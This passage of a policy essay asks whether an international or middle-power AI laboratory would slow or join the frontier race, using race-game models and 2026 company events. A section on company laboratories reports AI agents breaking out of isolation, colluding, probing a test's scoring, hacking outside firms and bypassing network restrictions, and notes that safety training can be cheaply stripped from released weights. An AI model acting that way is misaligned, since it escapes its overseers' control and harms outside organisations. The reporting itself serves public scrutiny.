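Leicht also thinks a consortium should not aim to be a follower. If Washington keeps the best models secret, followers will find it harder to copy them, and a second-best model won't protect anyone. If Washington lets everyone buy them, importing is cheaper. This argument overlooks the cases in between, such as the temporary restrictions of June 2026. A slightly weaker model that kept working would have been valuable while they lasted, much as a hospital needs a backup generator. But an open-weight model can serve as the backup, so governments needn't train one themselves unless good open-weight models stop being released.

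### Mergers and selective capacity

Companies can pool resources across borders without waiting for a treaty. Fortune (2026) presented Cohere's purchase of Aleph Alpha as a sign that middle powers might become a counterweight to the United States and China. The merged company has one management, and no member government can insist on its share of the work. It can also seek customers in both Canada and Germany immediately.

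Neither company was close to the frontier, so the deal did not create a frontier developer. It also moved control of a German company to Canada. aicentral asks whether Aleph Alpha's promises about European sovereignty will survive under a foreign owner, and notes that private investors eventually want to sell. A government could reduce this risk by taking a stake that lets it block a sale. Leicht proposes that his project buy about half of the middle powers' AI sector for $25 billion, not much more than the projected price of one leading cluster in 2028. He values these companies mainly for their staff, and thinks top researchers would not join a project built around firms they think have failed.

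Brookings recommends developing selected strengths instead of a complete AI industry. Its main example is Noetra, a Japanese venture that has raised money from 44 companies and organisations to build models for robots, factories, transport and health care. Noetra plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips, which are much newer than H100s. That is more than twice as many chips as EFAI's GPU-hours would use. Factories could help train a shared model without sending their raw data elsewhere, so competing companies might be willing to take part.

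Brookings would have middle powers concentrate on places such as hospitals, electricity grids and railways, where buyers care about who controls the system. A regulator might reject a Chinese controller for a power station however low its price. Middle powers would find it much harder to compete in ordinary factory automation, since China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Brookings also suggests keeping reserves of advanced chips so that a sudden export ban would not immediately stop important work.

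Britain's Sovereign AI unit takes a similar approach on a smaller scale. It invests in promising companies as a venture capital firm would, according to the Bennett School (2026), a public-policy school at Cambridge. One is Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design medicines. Isomorphic began as part of Alphabet, so a country can build expertise at home without owning all of it.

Selective capacity is less risky than a frontier laboratory because each part can be useful alone. A safer railway control system, for example, keeps its value even if the next American chatbot is much better. But Brookings estimates that the full strategy, a credible effort in physical and industrial AI, would take several hundred billion dollars over several years, which could be close to the cost of Leicht's project. It admits that the most plausible European and national funds can provide only tens of billions.

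Noetra's reliance on Nvidia also shows that selective capacity does not end dependence on American chips. Middle powers do have something to bargain with. In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj recounts Judith Dada's proposal in the *Economist* that they pool their strengths to win access to American models. These strengths include Dutch chipmaking machines, South Korean memory, Japanese equipment, and energy from Canada and Norway. Leicht's project would use some of the same strengths to protect its supply of American chips. Brookings warns against using such strengths as threats at all, because this would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid.

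A coalition could not easily use the threat of withholding chipmaking machines to secure both Nvidia chips for its laboratory and access to American models. If it promised to keep supplying the machines as long as the laboratory could buy the chips, it would have less left to offer for access to the models. Leicht acknowledges this drawback, which means governments would give up part of their fallback before they knew whether the laboratory could work.

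## Would a consortium slow the race or join it?

A consortium that raised enough money to reach the frontier would also affect the companies already there. It could ease the race or add to it, depending largely on whether its members would otherwise have been serious contenders themselves.

### Why rivals cut safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, x, and then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

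A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity, or how much it minds someone else's success. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose each team knows its own capability but not anyone else's. A team that trims its safety a little becomes slightly more likely to win, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it also takes on extra risk in all the cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects cancel out when

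s × e × (n − 1) / (1 − s′) = x

where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. (It comes in because more capable rivals also take more care. Their scores therefore lie closer together than their capabilities, and a small cut in safety overtakes more of them.) The solution is

s = x / (e(n − 1) + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

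With five teams and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level s = x/5, where x is its capability. If capabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, even a team with the highest possible capability takes only a fifth of the precautions it could. The most capable team wins, and its capability averages 5/6, so its safety averages 1/6 and the chance of disaster is 5/6. For n teams, the chance of disaster is 1 − n/((n + 1)(e(n − 1) + 1)).

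| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 5 | 1 | 83% |
| 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 72% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 62.5% |

The comparisons between rows are more useful than the percentages, which are not forecasts. The percentages are high because the example lets a team gain as much by dropping all its precautions as by going from the lowest capability to the highest. If capability mattered more, teams would gain less from cutting safety and the risk would be lower.

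An exclusive laboratory such as MAGIC is attractive because it would have no rivals. If rivals were the only reason to be careless, it would take every precaution and its risk would be zero. But a real monopoly could still be careless because it is overconfident or because a minister wants results before an election.

### Merging teams, adding one, or sharing the prize

People who say that a consortium would slow the race may be making any of three claims, and the model treats them differently.

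Merging teams lowers the risk. If five hostile teams become three, the chance of disaster falls from 83% to 75%. A laboratory that took over the frontier work of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have this effect.

Adding a team raises it, from 83% to 86% if there were already five and from 67% to 75% if there were two. This better describes a laboratory founded by middle powers, because their own developers are well behind. Pooling them would remove nobody from the front of the race, and if the laboratory caught up, the leaders would have a new rival. Belfield's American-led partnership would also start as an extra team, since he would bring in the remaining private projects only in its last phases.

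The third claim is that shared ownership lowers enmity. A country that would get half the benefit from someone else's success has e = 0.5 instead of 1. Three teams with e = 0.5 have a 62.5% chance of disaster, compared with 67% for two hostile teams. A consortium could therefore join a race between two hostile developers and still make it safer if enmity fell below 0.625. If it joined five hostile developers, enmity would have to fall below about 0.83.

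But the model uses one value of e for every team. A consortium that shares its profits among its members makes them friendlier to each other, but it doesn't improve relations between outsiders such as OpenAI and Anthropic. To lower enmity across the whole race, it would have to offer outsiders something, such as licences on good terms or a share of the income. OpenAI made a stronger commitment in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first.

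Merging can also raise enmity. If two national projects replace three companies with e = 0.5, and their governments see each other as enemies (e = 1), the chance of disaster rises from 62.5% to 67%, even though there are fewer teams. *AI race*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns of a danger outside the model: a race between governments could make the world less stable and a war between great powers more likely.

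### What the rivals know

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when every team knows every other team's capability. The most capable team then chooses its safety level based only on its lead over the second. If the lead is Δ, its safety level is Δ/e, again capped at 1.

If the leader has a capability of 0.9 and the second team has 0.6, the leader's safety under full enmity is 0.3. A consortium that enters at 0.4 changes nothing, because the leader has no reason to worry about it. One that enters at 0.8 lowers the leader's safety to 0.1. So a public laboratory that trails by years would probably add little to the pressure on the leading companies, but it would add a lot as it caught up. If it took the lead, its own safety would depend on how far ahead it was.

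In this model, the risk of disaster is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With three fully hostile teams (enmity e = 1), the risk is 67% in that case and 75% if each team knows only its own capability. If they also know their rivals' capabilities, the risk stays at 75%, but with e = 0.5 that extra knowledge lowers it from 62.5% to 53%.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modeled a contest in which a team with a small lead wins only some of the time. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to decide them. Teams that learn they are far apart can relax, while teams that learn they are close may cut more corners. On balance, openness about capability was safer than secrecy unless a small lead was very likely to decide the race.

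Being ahead isn't very decisive in the current market, since OpenAI and Anthropic both sell their models to large numbers of customers and have taken turns in front. It would matter more if AI began to do most AI research, because a developer slightly ahead could use its better model to pull further ahead.

### What the model leaves out

The advice to merge teams does not always hold, even within the model. When capability matters much more than precautions, only weak teams gain from cutting safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If capabilities range from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 1 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

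The model also has a single prize and a fixed number of teams, so an attractive prize cannot draw in new ones. Teams cannot spend more to improve their capability. A merged team is no more capable than its members were, although greater capability is the usual reason to form a consortium. Each team makes its safety decision only once, so it cannot become more cautious after a near miss.

*AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, identifies two more gaps in the model. The model has no regulator, and it assumes that safety never improves performance. Real developers do benefit from being careful, since a bank or hospital may refuse to buy an AI system it can't trust.

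Dario Amodei has built Anthropic's strategy on this second point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies compete on safety as well as speed. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into racing towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He also thinks the safety standards at the top of the industry are still far too low.

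A public laboratory could compete with private companies. By adopting a good safety practice, it might make that practice look normal and put pressure on companies that lacked it. It would have more influence if companies wanted to hire the same people or sell to the same customers, but they would then also regard it as a rival.

### How outsiders might respond

Pooling removes some rivalry between members. States that own a laboratory together have no reason to hide its progress from each other or rush to beat each other. They can also agree to be more careful than they would be as competitors, which separate rivals find hard because each would gain by breaking the agreement. But if the laboratory looks like an attempt to dominate everyone else, states outside it may start racing, or race harder.

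In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see three dangers in racing: America might lose, fear of a sudden shift in power might start a war, and people might lose control of the AI, whoever built it. They think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the American programme could push China into racing.

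*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes and disputes the view of the two countries' choices that underlies the argument for racing. On this view, each government gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each government therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced than that both did.

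They reply that racing also adds catastrophic risks, which fall on the winner too. They intend their numbers only to rank outcomes, but changing them slightly shows why the reply matters. Suppose each country that races adds risk that lowers both sides' payoffs by 1.5.

| | Racing adds no risk | Each racer costs both sides 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races | Racer 4, other 0 | Racer 2.5, other −1.5 |
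| Both race | 2 each | −1 each |

In the second column, a government does best by doing what the other does. If the other waits, it should wait, which gives it 3 rather than 2.5. If the other races, it should race, which gives it −1 rather than −1.5. Racing is therefore better only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to race. Publicly announcing a Manhattan Project could raise China's estimate above 50%. But if China were already racing, America would do worse by staying out, so the disagreement is largely about what China intends.

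A much milder plan provides some evidence of how outsiders react. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate to limit the pace of AI, and that their governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He also wanted to keep export controls on China. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But the hostility did not stop all cooperation, and later that month the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

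A middle-power laboratory would probably alarm China less than an American one, since few people expect countries like Canada and France to dominate the world. It might annoy Washington more, as the draft letter about Pax Silica suggests. An allied laboratory led by the United States would be the most likely to provoke China, because it would combine the most resources and exclude China by design.

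### Can companies hold back on their own?

If companies could restrain themselves, governments would have less need for a consortium to slow the race. The leading companies tried to do this several times in 2026, with mixed results.

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it weakened that policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to the rule that the model predicts when teams know each other's capabilities, where the leader's caution depends on its lead. The change also reflects a real problem, since a company that pauses alone might let a less careful one take the lead.

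In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. They did not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes disagreements among the signatories. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the methods themselves before the government stepped in.

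OpenAI slowed down alone the following month, after its agents had broken into another company's systems. For two weeks it stopped one kind of training on models it intended to release, and it held back its largest planned training run. OpenAI wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. The hold on the large run ended on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for further safety and security work. It later said this came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

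These pauses contradict the simplest version of the racing argument, in which no company ever slows down by itself. But they followed serious incidents at the company that paused, so they are better evidence that a developer will stop to fix a visible failure than that it will stop because a future model might be dangerous.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked for the second kind of restraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warning that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom". He proposed that companies and then governments coordinate, starting with independent evaluators who would work inside each company with an employee's access. Anthropic committed itself only to that first step. Amodei wrote that he had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thought an extra year or two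 of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind connected the plan to his own proposal for a standards body that would test models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown. President Trump rejected the idea because he feared losing ground to China (Homeland Security Newswire, *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*).

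Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about commercial incentives but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. A company that is ahead benefits if a slowdown preserves the ranking. Amodei himself says that one advantage of coordinated pacing is that developers would keep their commercial position and America its lead. His warning may still be right, but his stake in the outcome is a reason not to let him set the pace.

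### Six weeks and fourteen days

The clearest test came after Anthropic's shares began trading, when Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had forced the delay. He called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

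The delay is small compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. Earlier in November METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems and had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Even if a delay stopped all progress for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year at double speed would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed. Anthropic also continued smaller research runs during the delay, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes.

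Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build the next. Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* takes the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. If a company produced a frontier model every 120 days and needed each one to start work on the next, waiting 14 days would lengthen the cycle by 12%, and waiting 90 days would lengthen it by 75%. Amodei may increase Anthropic's wait over time, but for now the company has committed to a much shorter wait on its own than he thinks all companies should observe together.

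Outsiders also have trouble checking what Anthropic does. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when it is ready. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because the company's October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, including two models ten days before its shares began trading. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

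OpenAI has the same difficulty seeing what its rivals do. When an interviewer asked Altman on 18 November whether Anthropic's methods were safe, he replied, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing". He called this a "race dynamic in the fog of war" (TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*). The race model seems to suggest that uncertainty helps, but its teams are uncertain only about capability. They can still work out how careful their rivals would be at any level of capability, which Altman says he cannot do. A company that wrongly thinks its competitors are reckless may take more risks than it needs to.

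OpenAI proposes shared standards under which a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each new level of capability. It argues in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) that this would protect cautious companies from losing ground. OpenAI has also decided to publish a measure of its models' progress, despite the commercial sensitivity. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results suggest that publishing it could calm rivals who turn out to be far behind or far ahead, and alarm those who turn out to be close.

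Companies restrained themselves in 2026, but only for weeks at a time and on terms they set and could change. Amodei now thinks only a law can ensure that all developers comply.

### Does slowing down require a shared laboratory?

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all want common rules, none of which requires a jointly owned laboratory. A law could impose the same waiting period on every American developer without merging any of them. In the model, this would set a minimum for s and leave n unchanged.

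Companies may not be free to agree among themselves to slow down, since competition law could treat them as a cartel. Amodei thinks some forms of coordination need government support for this reason. Altman thinks companies can start building trust without waiting for an exemption from that law, and need their government mainly for international coordination, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026). Governments can avoid this problem by limiting development through a treaty. Amodei has also said that it was always strange for a private company to build this technology, and that he would accept some form of joint governance by democratic governments. That might mean shared rules or shared ownership, but only shared ownership would make it a consortium.

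A new consortium could even make common rules harder to keep. If the American companies slowed down and a foreign public laboratory did not, the laboratory would narrow their lead, and the companies could cite it when asking for an exemption. The consortium's founders could prevent this by accepting the same limits from the start. They would give up little at first, because Anthropic's waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, and the laboratory would not have one for years. The limits would start to constrain the laboratory only when it caught up, and members who had funded it in order to catch up might then want to break their promise. The founders would therefore do better to write the limits into the treaty or contract, and let outside inspectors check compliance, while the laboratory is still behind.

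## Would a public laboratory be safer than a company?

Even with common limits, people inside a laboratory have to decide whether a model is safe enough to test, train further or release. Supporters of public ownership expect officials to make these decisions more carefully than company managers would, even without pressure from a close rival.

### Investors, budgets and duties to report

A company has to earn back its investors' money. Anthropic has committed to pay roughly $190 million a day over the next 12 months, whether or not its next model is ready. A public laboratory would have no shareholders, and if its members paid in advance, it would not need a new product to cover its bills. If the €25 billion of data centres in Petropoulos and colleagues' design lasted four years, each day they sat idle during a delay would still waste about €17 million, but the directors could accept that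 loss without worrying about a share price.

Anthropic told investors that its models may develop faster than it can put safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton business school calls this a governance problem, because the company wants money to build more autonomous AI while admitting that safety could fall behind.

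Anthropic's legal structure gives it some protection from its shareholders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors. On most other matters, the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share. Ordinary shareholders therefore cannot force the company to put profit first.

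The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so a lot depends on seven people. He also thinks Anthropic is understating to investors how much it would sacrifice for safety. If he is right, selling shares has already affected what the company says, though not necessarily what it does.

A public laboratory could also pay for the kind of safety research that, by Nelson's argument, companies underfund. The European design's budget for basic science could come to €2.5–3 billion a year. Only part of that would go to safety, but the whole sum is over a hundred times what Britain's Alignment Project started with.

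Governments could also require the laboratory to report dangerous results, but they can require the same of companies. American securities law already requires Anthropic to tell investors about serious risks. The first risk in its prospectus is that its models have taken "harmful actions that no user or third party directed", as quoted in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. That law protects investors, so it may not cover an accident that hurts other people without reducing profits. A broader law could cover such accidents without changing who owns the laboratory.

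### Do AI companies spend only 2% on safety?

The Centre for Future Generations claims in its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* that other industries invest 50–90% of their research budgets in safety, while the AI industry invests only about 2%. The 2% figure doesn't measure anyone's budget. If it did, the comparison would be a strong argument for public funding.

The centre cites its own earlier report, *We have no Science of safe AI*, published under its former name, the International Center for Future Generations. The report's text gives 2% as the share of published AI research that deals with safety. A chart on the next page presents the same 2% as spending by AI companies and on that basis puts drug companies' spending 45 times higher.

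The original figure comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research project at Georgetown University. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 safety articles published between 2017 and 2022 and estimated that they made up 2% of all AI articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about the same share a year later. Many of the articles came from universities such as Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. ETO left out unpublished research, which makes up much of companies' work, and used a broad definition of safety that includes topics such as gender bias. Safety's share of papers at the main machine-learning conferences has also risen sharply since then.

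Estimates of how much a company devotes to safety depend heavily on the measure used. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom work on safety. It spends $1 billion on staff and $9 billion on computing, and the safety team uses 1% of the computing. Safety takes 10% of the staff but only 1.9% of the budget. If the company publishes its safety work and keeps most other research secret, safety could account for half of its papers.

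The true share of spending could therefore be close to 2%, but outsiders don't know, and there are better reasons for concern than that figure. Epoch AI breaks down three AI companies' spending into computing, staff and other costs, with no separate figure for safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly counted the industry's safety staff and thought they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power for safety work but never delivered it, according to the International Center for Future Generations.

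The comparison with drug companies also supports a different conclusion from the centre's. The 90% figure includes clinical trials, which test whether a drug works as well as whether it is safe. Private companies pay for these trials because regulators won't approve a drug without them, so governments got this spending through regulation, without owning the companies.

### Company laboratories in 2026

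In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Some of them broke into real computers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

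The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Anthropic had similar problems. It disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during wrongly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). It disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). Later that month, an OpenAI agent got past network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

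The companies deserve serious criticism for these incidents, because they failed to contain systems they knew could hack. But the incidents happened during testing or training, and a public laboratory would also need to test its models' hacking abilities. More time and less commercial pressure might have helped staff find the faulty settings. Nobody has shown that haste caused the mistakes, though, and there is no public laboratory at the frontier to compare with the companies.

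### Challenger and Windscale

NASA has no investors, but on 28 January 1986 it launched the space shuttle Challenger after engineers had advised against it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) explains how NASA decided to launch.

Rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets kept hot gas from escaping through the joints. The gas had damaged seals on earlier flights, but NASA had kept flying. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, warned that cold could stop the seals from working. The forecast was below freezing, and they recommended not launching below 12°C, the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight.

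NASA managers who oversaw the boosters challenged this advice. Thiokol's managers then discussed it privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The air temperature at launch was about 2°C, and a seal failed. The senior NASA officials who gave the final approval did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching.

The commission found that NASA's schedule had put heavy pressure on its staff. The agency flew nine missions in 1985 and aimed for 24 a year by 1990, but it had cut its safety staff. The commission also concluded that Thiokol changed its advice "to accommodate a major customer". In this case, the cautious engineers worked for a private company, and a public agency pressured their managers.

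NASA's managers also thought the shuttle was much safer than its engineers did. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, heard estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight that ranged from 1 in 100, mostly from engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was about 22% (1 − 0.99²⁵) by the engineers' estimate and 0.025% by the managers'. A public AI laboratory whose directors had promised governments a model by a certain date could be tempted to believe the lower estimate too.

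Public ownership did make it easier to learn from the disaster. The commission questioned witnesses in public and published its report within about four months. NASA still didn't learn enough. In 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia and seven more people, and investigators again found schedule pressure and poor communication about safety.

Governments are less open when a programme has military value. In October 1957 a fire in a British reactor at Windscale, which made material for nuclear weapons, spread radioactive material over the surrounding countryside. The site had been under pressure to produce more for Britain's hydrogen bomb. According to Lorna Arnold's *Windscale 1957* (1992), the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, kept the full inquiry report secret, partly because he feared that publishing it would damage nuclear cooperation with the United States. The government released it in 1988.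 A frontier AI laboratory might be closer to Windscale than to the shuttle programme in how much the government discloses.

There is some evidence broader than individual disasters, which are easy to pick to suit an argument. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared how well public and private organisations followed American clean-air and drinking-water laws. The public ones broke the laws more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them.

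Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) studied American reactors that moved from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold power on the open market. Safety did not get worse, and it improved on some measures. A reactor that shuts down after a fault costs its owner a lot of money, so the pursuit of profit can encourage safety. That incentive is weaker when a company's AI agent breaks into someone else's computers, because much of the harm falls on people outside the company.

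Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests rules that address several of NASA's mistakes. She assumes that the American government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence, without saying whether it should. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on a list of dangerous ones, and whenever effective compute grew by a set factor. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power.)

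When she wrote, OpenAI's safety policy called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. Over a 16-fold increase, these policies would call for four rounds of tests at OpenAI, two at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind.

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, staff who disagreed with a decision could ask for a formal ruling and have someone else argue their case anonymously. Both technical staff and leaders could order an emergency pause. A board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, would have to approve each new stage of training. A similar approval rule would have let Thiokol's engineers take their objection to people who weren't responsible for the launch schedule. But government control doesn't bring these safeguards automatically, so Hastings-Woodhouse has to add them, and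 a law could impose most of them on private companies.

### Publishing the science, protecting the models

A public laboratory would also have to decide how much to publish. Scientists find each other's mistakes by repeating experiments, which they can't do with a model they are not allowed to use. But publishing the model can also give it to people who would misuse it.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the underlying knowledge stays in the model. The International Center for Future Generations reports that anyone with a model's parameters can remove this training for as little as $200. A laboratory that publishes the parameters therefore has to assume that some people will use the model without its safeguards.

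A model can be dangerous even if the laboratory never releases it. Safety researchers sometimes build models with harmful traits to test ways of detecting or removing those traits, and someone could steal such a model. A study by the research organisation RAND, cited by Hastings-Woodhouse, found that companies may need government help to stop theft by determined states. A public laboratory might get that help more easily, although governments can protect private laboratories too.

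Giving many states a copy of a model makes theft more likely. If each site that holds a copy has an independent 2% chance of having it stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is 18% with ten sites and 40% with 25, one for each CERN member. A joint laboratory would therefore be safer keeping its most dangerous models at one site and letting researchers from all the member states work on them there.

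A public laboratory could still publish many of its methods, along with accident reports and studies of weaker models. For everything else, the Centre for Future Generations recommends giving researchers different levels of access depending on the risk.

### A laboratory that studies other people's models

A public laboratory could avoid some of these problems by not building frontier models. In a 2024 essay for Chatham House, Elliot Jones examines a CERN-like body that would only research safety. It could develop reliability tests, auditing tools and data for finding harmful biases in models. With its own computing power, it could also compare models from different companies, which no company can easily do alone.

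To study the best models, the laboratory would need access to the models, their training data and details of their design. Without this access, it would learn about new models late, and good researchers might not want to work there. Companies have voluntarily promised to admit some researchers, but Jones doubts the value of these promises without legal force. He points to the aerospace industry, where companies must share some safety information.

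Companies also have reason to be wary, because some tests may require a copy of the model, which would put trade secrets at risk and give thieves another target. Jones thinks this matters less for interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, because it may not need the newest models. But the International Center for Future Generations warns that findings about smaller models often don't carry over to larger ones. If so, a laboratory that studied only old models would be safer from theft but might miss the most important dangers.

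The laboratory could instead send its researchers to the companies, so that the models stayed on company premises. This would also answer Jones's worry that a separate institution would take safety researchers away from the places where new risks appear. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in September 2026 to admit independent evaluators, so the idea is more practical than when he wrote. But researchers who depend on a company for access may hesitate to criticise it. Public funding and a legal right of entry would make them more independent.

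Jones does not think such a laboratory would be enough. Some harms appear only once people use a system, and others involve disputes about values that technical tests can't settle. He considers the laboratory a credible option but warns that it could be too expensive, too cumbersome or unnecessary.

Researchers at Forethought suggest narrowing a joint project in a different way, by first developing abilities that help people manage AI and holding back the most dangerous ones. A model that helps experts check an arms-control agreement or forecast risks would come before one that can design weapons or automate AI research. This would give governments better tools by the time they had to deal with more dangerous systems.

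Forethought's idea is difficult to apply because one training run produces many abilities at once. A model good enough to find flaws in other AI systems may also be good at building them, and nobody yet knows how to reliably remove one ability from a finished model. The same overlap affects safety tests. About half of the commonly used safety benchmarks are highly correlated with general ability, according to a study cited by the International Center for Future Generations. For example, TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, has a correlation of 81%. A project could therefore report progress on safety when it had mostly made its model more capable. Forethought's idea would work best for specialised tools and for deciding what to do with an existing model.

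### Inspections instead of a laboratory

Some people who want a treaty on dangerous AI think a shared laboratory is a distraction. They believe the main obstacle to safety is a lack of political will and enforcement, which more research won't fix. Governments are most likely to agree on a laboratory that tries to catch up with the leading companies, and such a laboratory would do little to restrain them. Merging the leading developers into one cautious project might help more, but few expect it to happen. On this view, governments should first agree on limits that no developer may cross, and then appoint inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

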